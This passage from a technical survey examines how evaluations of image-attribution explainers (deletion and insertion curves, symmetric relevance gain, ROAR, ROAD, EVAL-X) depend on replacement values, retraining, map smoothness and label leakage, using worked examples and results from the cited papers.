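There are reasons to use either logits or probabilities. *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) uses logits because a class's probability also changes when the evidence for other classes changes. With logits, however, the area under the curve may fall outside the range from 0 to 1, even after division by the starting logit. Probabilities have a clear meaning that logits lack. Adding the same amount to every logit also leaves all probabilities unchanged, so an altered network can give exactly the same answers as before while its logits, and any curve drawn from them, look quite different. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this problem with Grad-CAM, whose map for a football changes when it is computed from logits but not from probabilities.

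An explainer's map can also be computed for either logits or probabilities. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that relatives of Grad-CAM tended to do better when they explained probabilities, while explainers that add up gradients along a path did better with logits, although the differences shrank as the number of classes grew. In language models, *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) measured a rank correlation of only 0.62 between importance for a word's logit and importance for its probability. A benchmark that scores every map by probability may therefore put an explainer at a disadvantage just because it was run on logits.

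## One classifier scored with many replacement values

Deletion and insertion tests replace the features they remove with another value, and the choice of value can change which feature matters more. For example, the linear classifier $f=x_1+2x_2$ gives the input $x=(0.9,\ 0.5)$ a score of 1.9. Replacing the first feature with 0 lowers the score by 0.9, and replacing the second with 0 lowers it by 1.0, so the second matters more. If the replacement value is 0.5, the first feature matters more, since replacing it lowers the score by 0.4, while replacing the second, which was already 0.5, changes nothing.

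| Replacement value | Fall when $x_1$ goes | Fall when $x_2$ goes | Deletion AUC, $x_1$ first | Deletion AUC, $x_2$ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.975 | **0.925** |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | **1.6** | 1.8 |

The correct order reverses even though the classifier is fully known and its features do not interact. In any linear classifier $f=\sum_i w_ix_i+b$, replacing $x_i$ with $r_i$ lowers the score by $w_i(x_i-r_i)$, and sorting the features by this amount gives the best possible result on both tests. The correct order therefore depends on the tester's choice of $r_i$ as well as on the input and the classifier's weights.

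The same thing happens in images. A test that replaces pixels with 0 (black) cannot measure the importance of pixels that are already black, such as those in the gap that distinguishes a white 3 from a white 8 on a black background.

### Which explainers a linear classifier favours

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) works out what this means for particular explainers. Its first proposition concerns a linear classifier and a replacement value of 0. In this case, Gradient × Input (each feature times its gradient), Integrated Gradients, RISE and Occlusion (the sliding window) all rank the features by $w_ix_i$, which gives the lowest deletion AUC. Saliency (the plain gradient) and SmoothGrad (the gradient averaged over noisy copies of the input) rank them by $w_i$ alone, so they can have a higher, and therefore worse, deletion AUC.

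In the second proposition, the test adds noise to a feature instead of overwriting it, with the noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The score then changes by $w_i/2$ on average, whatever the feature's value was. Picard and colleagues conclude that Saliency and SmoothGrad are now the best explainers, because they rank the feature with the largest weight first.

The proof has a sign error. Noise between 0 and 1 can only raise a feature, so disturbing a feature with a positive weight raises the score, and the deletion AUC is lowest when the feature with the smallest weight is disturbed first. In the example above, disturbing $x_1$ first raises the score from 1.9 to 2.4 on average, and disturbing $x_2$ first raises it to 2.9. Saliency puts $x_2$ first, which is the worse order. The order in the proof would be right if the noise lowered the features. The wider conclusion still holds, because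 the best order depends on $w_ix_i$ in one test and on $w_i$ in the other.

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, argue instead that a removal test should not be used to grade an explainer designed to measure sensitivity, because the test measures contributions. Both quantities correctly describe a linear classifier, but the weight $w_i$ measures how sensitive the score is to a small change in the feature, while $w_ix_i$ measures how much the feature contributes to the score.

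The formula also applies to LIME and Kernel SHAP, which the propositions leave out. On a linear classifier, both produce $w_i(x_i-r_i)$, where $r_i$ is the replacement value the explainer used, apart from sampling error and LIME's mild penalty. They therefore give the ideal order for a test that uses the same replacement value, but possibly a bad one for any other test. In the example, SHAP values computed with a replacement value of 0 rank $x_2$ first, which is the worst order in a test that uses 0.5.

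### Eleven replacement values on ImageNet

Deep networks are not linear, so Picard and colleagues also ran the experiment. They took one ResNet50, more than 15 explainers and over 2,000 ImageNet images, and changed only the replacement value. The eleven values were:

- zero, a random colour, the average colour of the dataset, its median colour, and the average colour of the picture itself
- uniform noise and normally distributed noise
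- the picture's own pixels, shuffled across the whole picture or within a small area
- the picture with either the strengths or the positions of its wave patterns scrambled (the magnitude and phase of its Fourier transform)

The deletion ranking changed so much with the replacement value that a researcher could favour a particular explainer by choosing the value that ranked it highest. Deletion rankings were equally unstable for a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches.

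Insertion rankings were much steadier on the ResNet50 and somewhat less steady on the transformer. Picard and colleagues think this steadiness arises because the insertion score depends mostly on out-of-distribution inputs, so it may not be a good reason to prefer insertion. At every step, they measured how far the network's internal representation of the altered picture was from that of the nearest training image. By this measure, about 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution inputs, while about 80% of the deletion score came from inputs that were still fairly ordinary.

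The difference comes from the shape of the curves. A deletion curve is high only at the start, when the picture is almost intact, so most of its area comes from there. An insertion curve starts from a picture made up entirely of the replacement value, and much of its area builds up while a large part of the picture is still missing. Picard and colleagues suggest that the maps that score best on insertion are those that bring the network back to familiar inputs in the fewest steps, whatever the replacement value. The 80% figure depends on the cutoff chosen for a continuous distance, but the contrast between the two tests is large.

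### When the score falls because the input is strange

A class score can fall because the removed features were important or because the altered image is out of distribution, and the curve looks the same in both cases.

Wang and Wang found a case where the second reason seems to dominate. They masked the pixels of ImageNet pictures for a VGG-16 network, once in Grad-CAM's order and once in a random order. At first, the random order lowered the score faster. In a deletion test, this result would mean that a random order explains the network better than Grad-CAM does.

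The pattern of the masked pixels probably explains this result. Grad-CAM marks a compact region, so its masked pixels lie next to one another, whereas random masking scatters holes over the whole picture. Three gradient-based explainers whose top pixels are also scattered did better than the explainers that mark connected regions. To test the effect of location separately from that of scatter, Wang and Wang took the 15,000 to 30,000 pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest, out of roughly 50,000 in each picture, and masked them in random order. This lowered the score faster than either masking in Grad-CAM's order or masking random pixels from the whole picture. Grad-CAM had therefore found pixels that mattered, and scattering the holes lowered the score further.

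A test that removes one pixel at a time thus favors explainers with grainy maps over LIME, Kernel SHAP and Grad-CAM, which mark patches. Removing whole patches for every explainer eliminates most of that advantage.

A strange enough replacement value can erase the differences between explainers altogether. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven explainers on a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into three classes: no lesion, benign and malignant. A transformer can also run with some patches left out of its calculations, a procedure called attention masking, which needs no replacement value at all. These are some of the deletion AUCs:

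| Ordering | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

When the replacement value is "black", which is far darker than anything in the scans, every explainer scores within 0.01 of the random ordering, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than chance. Poolpol and colleagues average over three classes, so an area of about a third is consistent with the network returning nearly the same answer for every blackened scan. With attention masking, HiResCAM beats the random ordering by almost 0.1 and Grad-CAM by 0.18.

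First place alternates between Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, which follows the transformer's attention from layer to layer and weights it by gradients. Their scores differ by far less than the margins of error, so the main difference between the columns is how far the good explainers score above chance. The network classified only 57% of the test scans correctly, and the results cover only one network on one task.

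How strange an input is to a network also depends on the network's training. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) compared two networks with the same ResNet50 design. The standard version lost confidence quickly as patches were replaced with the average colour. The other had trained on heavily altered pictures and still recognised the class when most of the picture was gone. People therefore can't judge by eye whether a patch is neutral.

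This is the reason some researchers retrain the classifier on pictures with parts missing. Others look for a better replacement value.

### What a good replacement value would have to do

Picard and colleagues argue that a replacement value should remove information and keep the picture close to the training distribution. They measure how much information a value removes by how far the network's logits shrink as the value covers more of the picture. None of their eleven values met both criteria, and those that removed more information also pushed the pictures further out of distribution. Some values barely counted as empty, because the ResNet50 often assigned pictures made entirely of the replacement value to a class with high confidence.

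Inpainting uses an image generator to fill the removed region with something that fits the surroundings, so the result looks like an ordinary photograph. Picard and colleagues object that this can give a correct map a bad score, using a version of the husky-in-snow example. Suppose the classifier relies on the snow and the map correctly highlights it. The deletion test removes the snow first, but the generator paints new snow to match the rest of the landscape, so the classifier's score does not fall. When the test finally removes the dog, the generator paints snow there too, which adds evidence for the class.

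In their second example, one map picks pixels at random and another picks them in a structured way. The generator reconstructs nearly the same picture from both, so the two maps would get nearly the same deletion score. The score then depends as much on how well the generator reconstructs images as on how accurate the map is.

Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, use inpainting in a way that avoids part of this problem. They tell the generator what to paint:

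1. Find the class that the network ranks second for the picture.
2. Remove the top 10% to 50% of the picture according to the map, in patches of 16 × 16 pixels.
3. Have the generator Stable Diffusion fill the hole, with the name of the second class as its instruction.
4. Count a success only if the network now answers with that second class.
5. Weight each success by how far the explainer's new map for that class falls on the repainted area or on parts it had already marked for the class.

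On convolutional networks, SmoothGrad ranks first with each of the usual replacement values (deletion, blur and average colour), but Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient-based explainer, ranks first on this test. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad's scattered maps had raised its earlier scores, which agrees with what Wang and Wang saw.

Their test probably has its own bias, though, in favor of compact maps such as Grad-CAM's. They report that the generator struggles with isolated pixels, which is why they use patches, and it is presumably easier to paint a convincing cat into one large hole than into thirty small ones. The test also works only for classes that Stable Diffusion can draw, and step 5 uses the explainer being tested as part of its own evaluation. Cohen and colleagues emphasize that their ranking matches people's preferences better than the older tests do, but this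 is evidence about how plausible the explanations look to people.

Picard and colleagues conclude that the replacement should depend on the network and not on the picture. They compute one image per network that leaves its last layer with nothing to work on:

$$\varphi^*=\arg\min_{\varphi}\ \bigl\lVert f_\ell\bigl(\mathcal F^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})\bigr)\bigr\rVert^2 .$$

Here $f_\ell$ is the network up to its second-to-last layer, and $\mathcal F^{-1}$ turns wave patterns into an image. The search adjusts only the patterns' positions $\varphi$. It keeps their strengths $r$ fixed at their average over the dataset, so that the image has the texture of a photograph. If the output of $f_\ell$ reaches zero, the class scores come only from the constants in the last layer.

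At the same distance from the training data, this image removes information better than the eleven standard values. But the search for it may stop at a poor solution, as Picard and colleagues acknowledge. Each network also needs its own image, and these images look very different from one another, so comparing networks would also mean comparing replacement values. An image that is neutral as a whole may not be neutral when a piece of it is placed in the middle of a photograph, because this creates new edges. The better trade-off does not by itself establish that the image ranks explainers more accurately.

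### Forty set-ups and the symmetric relevance gain

Blücher and colleagues keep the ordinary replacement values and change the score. They built 40 versions of the test by combining four numbers of superpixels (25, 100, 500 and 5,000), the two ResNet50 networks and five replacement values. The replacement values were the average colour, patches from another photograph, a colour drawn from the picture itself, the output of a simple program that continues the surrounding colours, and inpainting by a diffusion model. In each version they ranked the same six explainers and a random ordering on 100 ImageNet pictures.

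Removing the most important features first produced 17 different rankings. Removing the least important first produced 23. Part of the disagreement concerned first place:

| Place | Other photograph, most important first | Other photograph, least important first | Diffusion model, most important first | Diffusion model, least important first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated Gradients | LRP | LRP | Integrated Gradients |
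| 2 | LRP | Saliency | Saliency | LRP |
| 3 | Saliency | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients | Saliency |

LRP stands for layer-wise relevance propagation. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a straight path from a reference picture to the actual one. It ranks first in two columns and last in the other two.

Blücher and colleagues found that the disagreement is related to the area under the curve for a random ordering. If that area is 0.2, the score falls quickly whichever features are replaced first, and even a perfect map can improve on chance by at most 0.2 when the most important features are replaced first. When the least important are replaced first, the aim is to keep the score high, and a map can improve on chance by up to 0.8. If the random area is 0.6, the two limits are 0.6 and 0.4. Each test therefore separates explainers well only with certain replacement values.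 The measured gaps between explainers fit this account, with correlations to the random area of 0.88 for the first test and −0.92 for the second.

The remedy is to add the two improvements together. The random area cancels out, and what remains is the symmetric relevance gain:

$$\mathrm{SRG}=\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{least important first}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{most important first}} .$$

Higher scores are better, a random ordering scores zero on average, and the room for improvement is always 1. Equation 3 in the preprint has its arrows reversed. It marks a high area as good when the most important features go first, which contradicts the paper's diagram and the formula for the gain.

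Deleting the least important features first is insertion run backwards, so the gain equals insertion AUC minus deletion AUC when both use the same replacement value. In the four-patch example, where each order scored better on one of the two tests, the gain is $0.6125-0.35=0.2625$ for A, B, C, D and $0.6625-0.425=0.2375$ for B, A, C, D, so the first order scores slightly higher.

With this score, the 40 versions produced 7 different rankings instead of 17 or 23, which differed only in the order of neighbours in the lower half. The scores also varied less. Across the 40 versions, the variance of LRP's result was 0.0005 for the gain, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the two one-sided improvements.

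Picard and colleagues tried the same remedy on a ResNet50 with 12 explainers and 10 replacement values, and found its rankings as unstable as those of deletion and insertion. They think Blücher and colleagues got a stable result because none of their replacement values removes much information. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the patches from other photographs, which made the class score fall steeply. Part of the difference may come from the number of methods compared. Twelve explainers form 66 pairs that can change places, while Blücher and colleagues' six explainers and random ordering form only 21, some of which were far apart.

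The two-feature classifier supports Picard and colleagues on the principle. Ranking $x_2$ first gives a gain of 0.05 when the replacement value is 0 and −0.2 when it is 0.5. Subtracting one area from the other removes the effect of how quickly images degrade in general, but the right order still depends on the replacement value.

The two groups also disagree about what makes a replacement value good. Blücher and colleagues treat a high random area as a sign of reliability, because the network can still use whatever is left of the picture. But the network's score may also stay high because the replacement reveals what it covers, as the average colour does when outlines stay visible, or as a generator does when it repaints the snow. Picard and colleagues consider this a failure to remove information. The random area can be high in both cases, so it is not enough to tell them apart.

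One piece of evidence supports the generous reading. Blücher and colleagues compared diffusion inpainting with leaving patches out of a vision transformer's input. They found that the class score fell in much the same way with both methods, and that the network's internal representations of the remaining patches were similar.

### What sharing the replacement value is worth

Shapley values and the removal test both work by replacing features, so an explainer can use the same replacement value as the test that will grade it. Blücher and colleagues measured how much this helps. They used the standard ResNet50 and 25 superpixels, with the surrounding colours as the test's replacement value:

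| Explainer | Symmetric relevance gain |
|---|---|
| Shapley values, same replacement value as the test | 0.47 |
| Shapley values, average colour | 0.40 |
| LRP | 0.35 |
| PredDiff (removes one superpixel from the full picture) | 0.33 |
| Saliency | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.23 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.05 |

Using the same replacement value for the Shapley values and the scoring adds 0.07 to their lead over LRP. The Shapley values still led when scored with the average colour, the worst match among the values tried, so the match explains more than half of the lead but not all of it. The 0.07 is also several times the gap between LRP and PredDiff, so a match like this could easily decide a comparison between two explainers with similar scores.

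The benefit of matching varies. A mismatch worsened the Shapley values' score by 0.06 to 0.07 when the test used patches from other photographs, and by 0.001 to 0.04 when it used the average colour. On the one-sided test with the most important features first, no mismatch worsened the score by more than 0.015. In one case a mismatched explainer did slightly better than the matched one.

The Shapley values had another advantage, and these figures do not show how much it affected the scores. Blücher and colleagues computed them for the same 25 superpixels that the test removed. The gradient-based explainers and LRP produce a number for each pixel, so the researchers had to average those numbers over each superpixel. The comparison did not include LIME or Grad-CAM.

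Integrated Gradients can score worse when it shares the test's replacement value. *MambaLIFT* (2026) tests explainers on VMamba, a recent type of image network, with a score of the same form as the symmetric relevance gain but computed from logits. The test replaced pixels with the average colour. Integrated Gradients scored 0.42 when its reference picture was the same average colour and 2.54 when it averaged the results for four pictures of noise. The averaging cannot be the whole reason, because in an earlier run on other pictures a single blurred reference scored 2.11, against 0.32 for the average colour. A shared value gives the ideal order for linear classifiers, but in a deep network other weaknesses of an explainer can matter much more.

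### Comparing a map with its inverse

Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025), in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, arrived at nearly the same formula from another problem. A score of 0.6 means little if one doesn't know what other maps of the same picture would have scored. Their answer is to score the map, turn its ranking upside down, score it again and subtract:

$$\mathrm{QGE}=\Psi(e)-\Psi(e^{\mathrm{inv}}) .$$

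QGE stands for Quality Gap Estimate, $\Psi$ is any score for which higher is better, and $e$ is the map. The inverse map uses the same values but reverses the ranking of the features. For the map (0.1, −0.1, 9.0, 4.0), the inverse is (4.0, 9.0, −0.1, 0.1), so the most important feature becomes the least important. A QGE near zero means that the map's ranking is about as good as any other.

When $\Psi$ is the insertion AUC, QGE equals the symmetric relevance gain. QGE is more general because it also works with other scores, including those that compare a map with an annotated region.

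The usual alternative is to subtract the score of one random map. Eiras-Franco and colleagues compared the two methods on small tables of data with 9 or 10 features, where they could score every possible ranking (up to 3,628,800). They checked how often the ranking with the better original score in a pair also scored better after the subtraction. When they subtracted the score of the inverse, this held for about 85% of pairs. They needed more than six random maps to match that rate, which took several times as much computation.

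Insertion and deletion disagree on the other 15% of pairs, which are the ones that change places. QGE takes account of both, so these changes are not necessarily mistakes.

Eiras-Franco and colleagues also measured reliability on ImageNet, on a scale from 0 to 1. A reliable score changes little when they disturb the network or the picture slightly and a lot when they disturb either one severely. Reliability for pixel flipping rose from 0.634 with a random map to 0.849 with the inverse, but it hardly changed for two scores based on annotated regions. A more reliable score can still depend on the replacement value, and the ImageNet tests used only zero.

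### Choosing the settings after seeing the result

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, looked at what a researcher with a favourite explainer could do with so much freedom. Their simplest case uses 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, a small convolutional network and an area for which lower is better:

| Explainer | Uniform noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
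| Saliency | **20.23** | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |
| LRP | 25.19 | **19.31** |

Changing the replacement value from noise to blur moves LRP from last place to first and Kernel SHAP from second place to last. Either value is common in papers, so a reader who saw only one column would have no reason to doubt its ranking.

They then searched 18 settings, which combined three replacement values, three step sizes, and maps with or without rescaling. On a collection of small chest X-rays, each of the three explainers came first under some setting. The ImageNet ranking was harder to manipulate. Saliency stayed first whichever explainer they tried to help, although its lead over the runner-up could shrink from 3.8 points to less than half a point. The search used only 100 ImageNet pictures and three explainers, so it is weak evidence that rankings on large photographs are harder to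 manipulate in general.

Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank, which averages each explainer's rank over an agreed list of settings so that no single setting determines the result. With three explainers, the score runs from 0 for one that always comes first to 0.67 for one that always comes last. Over four datasets, LRP scored 0.29, Kernel SHAP 0.31 and Saliency 0.41. The standard deviations were 0.14, 0.31 and 0.30, so the order of LRP and Kernel SHAP means very little.

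Averaging makes cheating harder, but someone still has to choose which replacement values to include. Adding two more kinds of noise would give noise more weight, and the ranks also depend on which explainers are compared. Wickstrøm and colleagues also mention the extra computation, since every explainer has to be scored in every setting. A more basic problem is that averaging can hide clear answers to different questions. In the two-feature classifier, one order is right for a replacement value of 0 and the other for 0.5, yet their average ranks are equal.

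A cheaper safeguard is to name one replacement value in advance and then repeat the test with another. *MambaLIFT* does this for a new explainer of the same name, with the average colour as the main test and blur as the check, on 1,000 pictures that played no part in choosing the settings. Its closest rival is MambaLRP, a version of LRP for this type of network. These are the 95% confidence intervals for the new explainer's lead:

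| Network | Average colour | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| VMamba-T (smaller) | 0.22 to 0.35 | 0.003 to 0.12 |
| VMamba-B (larger) | 0.03 to 0.16 | −0.03 to 0.09 |

With blur, most of the lead disappears on the smaller network, and the two explainers are practically equal on the larger one. The choice of settings may have contributed to this, because each explainer ran with the setting that scored highest with the average colour. That setting was chosen from 15 for the new explainer and from five for MambaLRP.

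## Retraining the classifier after features are removed

One way to address the out-of-distribution problem is to train a new classifier on the damaged pictures, as Hooker, Erhan and colleagues did in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their test is called ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain. The new classifier has seen missing pixels in training, so its accuracy depends on what it can still learn from the pixels that remain.

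### ROAR

1. Train a classifier and compute an attribution map for every picture in the training set and the test set.
2. In every picture, overwrite the pixels that the map ranks highest with the average colour. Make separate versions of the dataset with the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% overwritten.
3. Train a new network of the same design from scratch on each altered training set, and measure its accuracy on the matching test set.
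4. Repeat each training five times and average the results.

Lower accuracy is better, because it means that the map found pixels the new network could not do without.

Hooker and colleagues used a ResNet50 and three collections of photographs: ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food-101 (101 kinds of dish). They tested 18 rankings and also ran the reverse test on each, keeping the top pixels and overwriting the rest. This produced 540 altered datasets, and they trained the model five times on each, for 2,700 trainings in total. The reverse test showed little difference between the explainers.

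The retrained network classified 63.5% of ImageNet pictures correctly after 90% of the pixels in each were removed at random, compared with 76.7% for intact pictures. The original network classified 0.5% of the same damaged pictures correctly. Most of its drop in accuracy therefore came from the unfamiliar input rather than lost information.

These are some of the accuracies after removing 90% of the pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy gradient maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance instead of their average.

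| Ordering | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0% | 83.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.3% | 80.9% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 59.8% | 75.7% |
| Plain gradient | 56.1% | 78.4% |
| Edge filter | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Random | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| VarGrad | 9.2% | 15.7% |

Four well-known explainers did worse than a random ordering and worse than an edge filter that doesn't use the classifier. When SmoothGrad chose which 90% of the pixels to remove from Birdsnap images, the retrained network lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. Hooker and colleagues write that the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did worse than the random ordering at every fraction of pixels removed. Their figures show a small exception on Birdsnap. When Guided Backpropagation chose 10% of the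 pixels to remove, accuracy fell slightly further than with the random ordering (to 58.5% against 60.1%).

The study did not include LIME, SHAP or Grad-CAM. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 with Grad-CAM and Deep SHAP. Grad-CAM was among the best explainers, while removing pixels in Deep SHAP's order did not lower accuracy until 70% of them were gone. Grad-CAM also did well on CIFAR-10 in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019). That comparison took 120 training runs (eight explainers, five fractions, three repeats), and the computation required ruled out ImageNet. ROAR has biases that could produce much of Grad-CAM's large lead over Deep SHAP in these results.

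### The retrained network is a different model

An attribution map describes the original classifier, but ROAR measures the accuracy of its replacement, which may solve the task in another way. Suppose that each input has three features. The features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are exact copies, 1 for a dog and 0 for a cat, and $x_3$ is noise. The original classifier uses only $x_1$. If half the inputs are dogs, the accuracies are:

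| Order of removal | Original, one removed | Original, two removed | Retrained, one removed | Retrained, two removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| $x_2, x_1, x_3$ | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

Removing $x_1$ destroys the original classifier's accuracy, but the retrained classifier loses no accuracy because it learns to use $x_2$. The first two orders describe the original classifier equally well, since it uses neither $x_2$ nor $x_3$, but ROAR gives the first a better score. The third order wrongly ranks $x_2$ highest and gets the same ROAR result as the first order.

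Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar colours, so many features are near-copies of each other. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a feature is gone, so they measure accuracy after removing several different fractions of the features and look for a sudden drop. A drop can show that a group of copies matters, but not which copy the original classifier used.

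They also argue that if accuracy does fall, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, give a case where this inference fails. Two features are independent coin tosses, and the class always equals the first. If a badly trained classifier relies on the second, a correct map ranks the second feature highest. ROAR then removes that feature, and the retrained network still predicts the class perfectly from the first. A fake map that always ranks the first feature highest, whatever the classifier does, gets a better score because removing that feature reduces the retrained network's accuracy to chance.

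So ROAR mainly measures where a dataset holds information about the classes. *GANMEX* (2020) interprets it similarly. Knowing this is useful for choosing which measurements to collect, but it is weaker evidence about why a particular network made a decision. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* makes the same objection to retraining, which keeps the inputs familiar by changing the function that the map was supposed to explain.

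### Blurring a map improves its score

ROAR also gives better scores to maps that mark compact areas. Song and colleagues compared two random controls on CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. One removed scattered pixels and the other removed a single rectangle of the same total area. With half of each picture removed, the retrained network reached 71% accuracy for scattered pixels and 28% for the rectangle. With 90% removed, the figures were 62% and 5%. Neither control uses the classifier, so the difference comes from the shape of the removed area. A network can learn to fill in scattered pixels from their neighbours, but it has much less information for filling in a large hole.

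Wang and Wang saw the opposite without retraining, where scattered holes did more damage than compact ones. Switching tests could therefore reverse a ranking of grainy and smooth maps even if both were equally accurate.

Song and colleagues then blurred existing maps. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the classifier, but it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets. Among unblurred maps, a simple measure of roughness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy. Only Grad-CAM showed no clear change after blurring, presumably because its maps are already coarse.

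*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* reports a similar effect. Its explainer scored slightly below Grad-CAM at first but matched it after smoothing. Smooth maps get an advantage whether or not they are accurate, so Grad-CAM's good ROAR results may be largely due to its coarse grid. This doesn't mean that Grad-CAM's maps are inaccurate.

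### When the hole gives away the class

Retraining creates another problem, because the new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted this extra cue, and *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) worked out how large its effect can be.

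In a task with two classes, "object on the left" and "object on the right", a good map marks the object, so ROAR cuts a hole on the left in one class and on the right in the other. This removes every pixel of the object, but the retrained network can still classify every picture by the position of the hole. Its accuracy stays at 100%, so the good map gets the worst possible score.

Rong and colleagues describe the leak with mutual information, written $I(a;b)$, which measures how much knowing $a$ reduces uncertainty about $b$. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask that records which pixels are missing, and $x'$ the picture after the holes have been filled, then

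$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information the picture adds about the class once the mask is known, and the test is meant to measure this term. The second is the information the mask alone gives about the class. The last is the information the mask would add for someone who already has the picture.

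In the left-right task, the mask alone carries one bit of information, which is enough to determine the class. If the holes are grey, the mask is visible in the image, so the last term is 0 and the full bit leaks. If the filling hides the holes perfectly, the last term is 1 and cancels the bit from the mask, so accuracy drops to chance.

The leak is large on real pictures too. On CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on the masks alone, with no pixel values. With masks from one variant of Integrated Gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, close to the 85% of a network trained on complete pictures. When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, another small network could locate nearly all of them.

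LIME may be particularly prone to this problem because its superpixels tend to follow outlines. If it marks a whole bird, removing the marked pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole.

### ROAD

As a remedy, Rong and colleagues propose noisy linear imputation, which makes the filled-in pixels harder to detect. They set each missing pixel equal to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. When neighbouring pixels are both missing, each appears in the other's equation, so a program solves all the equations together. They then add a little random noise to keep a network from recognising the exact averages.

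With this filling, retraining hardly changed the ranking of explainers, so Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining step. Their test, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), fills in the removed pixels and measures the accuracy of the original classifier, which avoids the problem of testing a different model. On CIFAR-10, ROAD took 33 seconds per explainer, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR.

The table gives rank correlations between tests of eight maps, four based on Integrated Gradients and four on Guided Backpropagation:

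| Tests compared | CIFAR-10, fixed colour | CIFAR-10, noisy linear | Food-101, fixed colour | Food-101, noisy linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| Most and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Most and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |

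The first two rows support skipping retraining on both large and small pictures. The evidence that the two removal orders agree is much weaker. On CIFAR-10 the new filling raises agreement from zero to about 0.6, but on Food-101 it lowers agreement for ROAD itself from 0.32 to −0.03. Rong and colleagues point out that the Food-101 curves are so close that small differences can change the ranking. They add that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since the two orders test different abilities.

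ROAD does not remove the preference for smooth maps. Song and colleagues found that blurring the maps improved ROAD results in 78 of 81 comparisons, slightly more often than with ROAR. The filling also becomes a blur when most of the picture is removed, and an ordinary classifier has been trained on few such pictures.

### Explanations that encode the answer

The leak through the mask is accidental in ROAR, but *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows that some explainers learn to produce it. These explainers train two networks together. A selector receives the whole input and picks a few features, and a predictor classifies the input from those features alone. The training rewards correct predictions and small selections.

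One such explainer, L2X, learned to classify handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel of each image, although no single pixel contains that much information about a digit. Its selector had classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in the position of the pixel it chose, for example one position for every 3 and another for every 7. The predictor had learned this code and did not need the pixel's value. Jethani and colleagues prove that one feature is enough for such a code whenever the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes.

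ROAR cannot expose this, because a network retrained on the selected pixels learns the code as well. The remedy, EVAL-X, is an evaluator trained on inputs in which a coin toss decides whether to hide each feature. These masks have nothing to do with the picture, so the evaluator never sees a code to learn and has to use the pixel values. It then grades the selections:

| Explainer | Digits, own predictor | Digits, EVAL-X | Chest X-rays, own predictor | Chest X-rays, EVAL-X |
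|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% | at least 73.0% | 52.3% |

INVASE is the same type of explainer as L2X. On digits, accuracy with L2X falls almost to the 10% expected from guessing. The X-ray task has two classes, an enlarged heart or a normal one, and accuracy with both explainers is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

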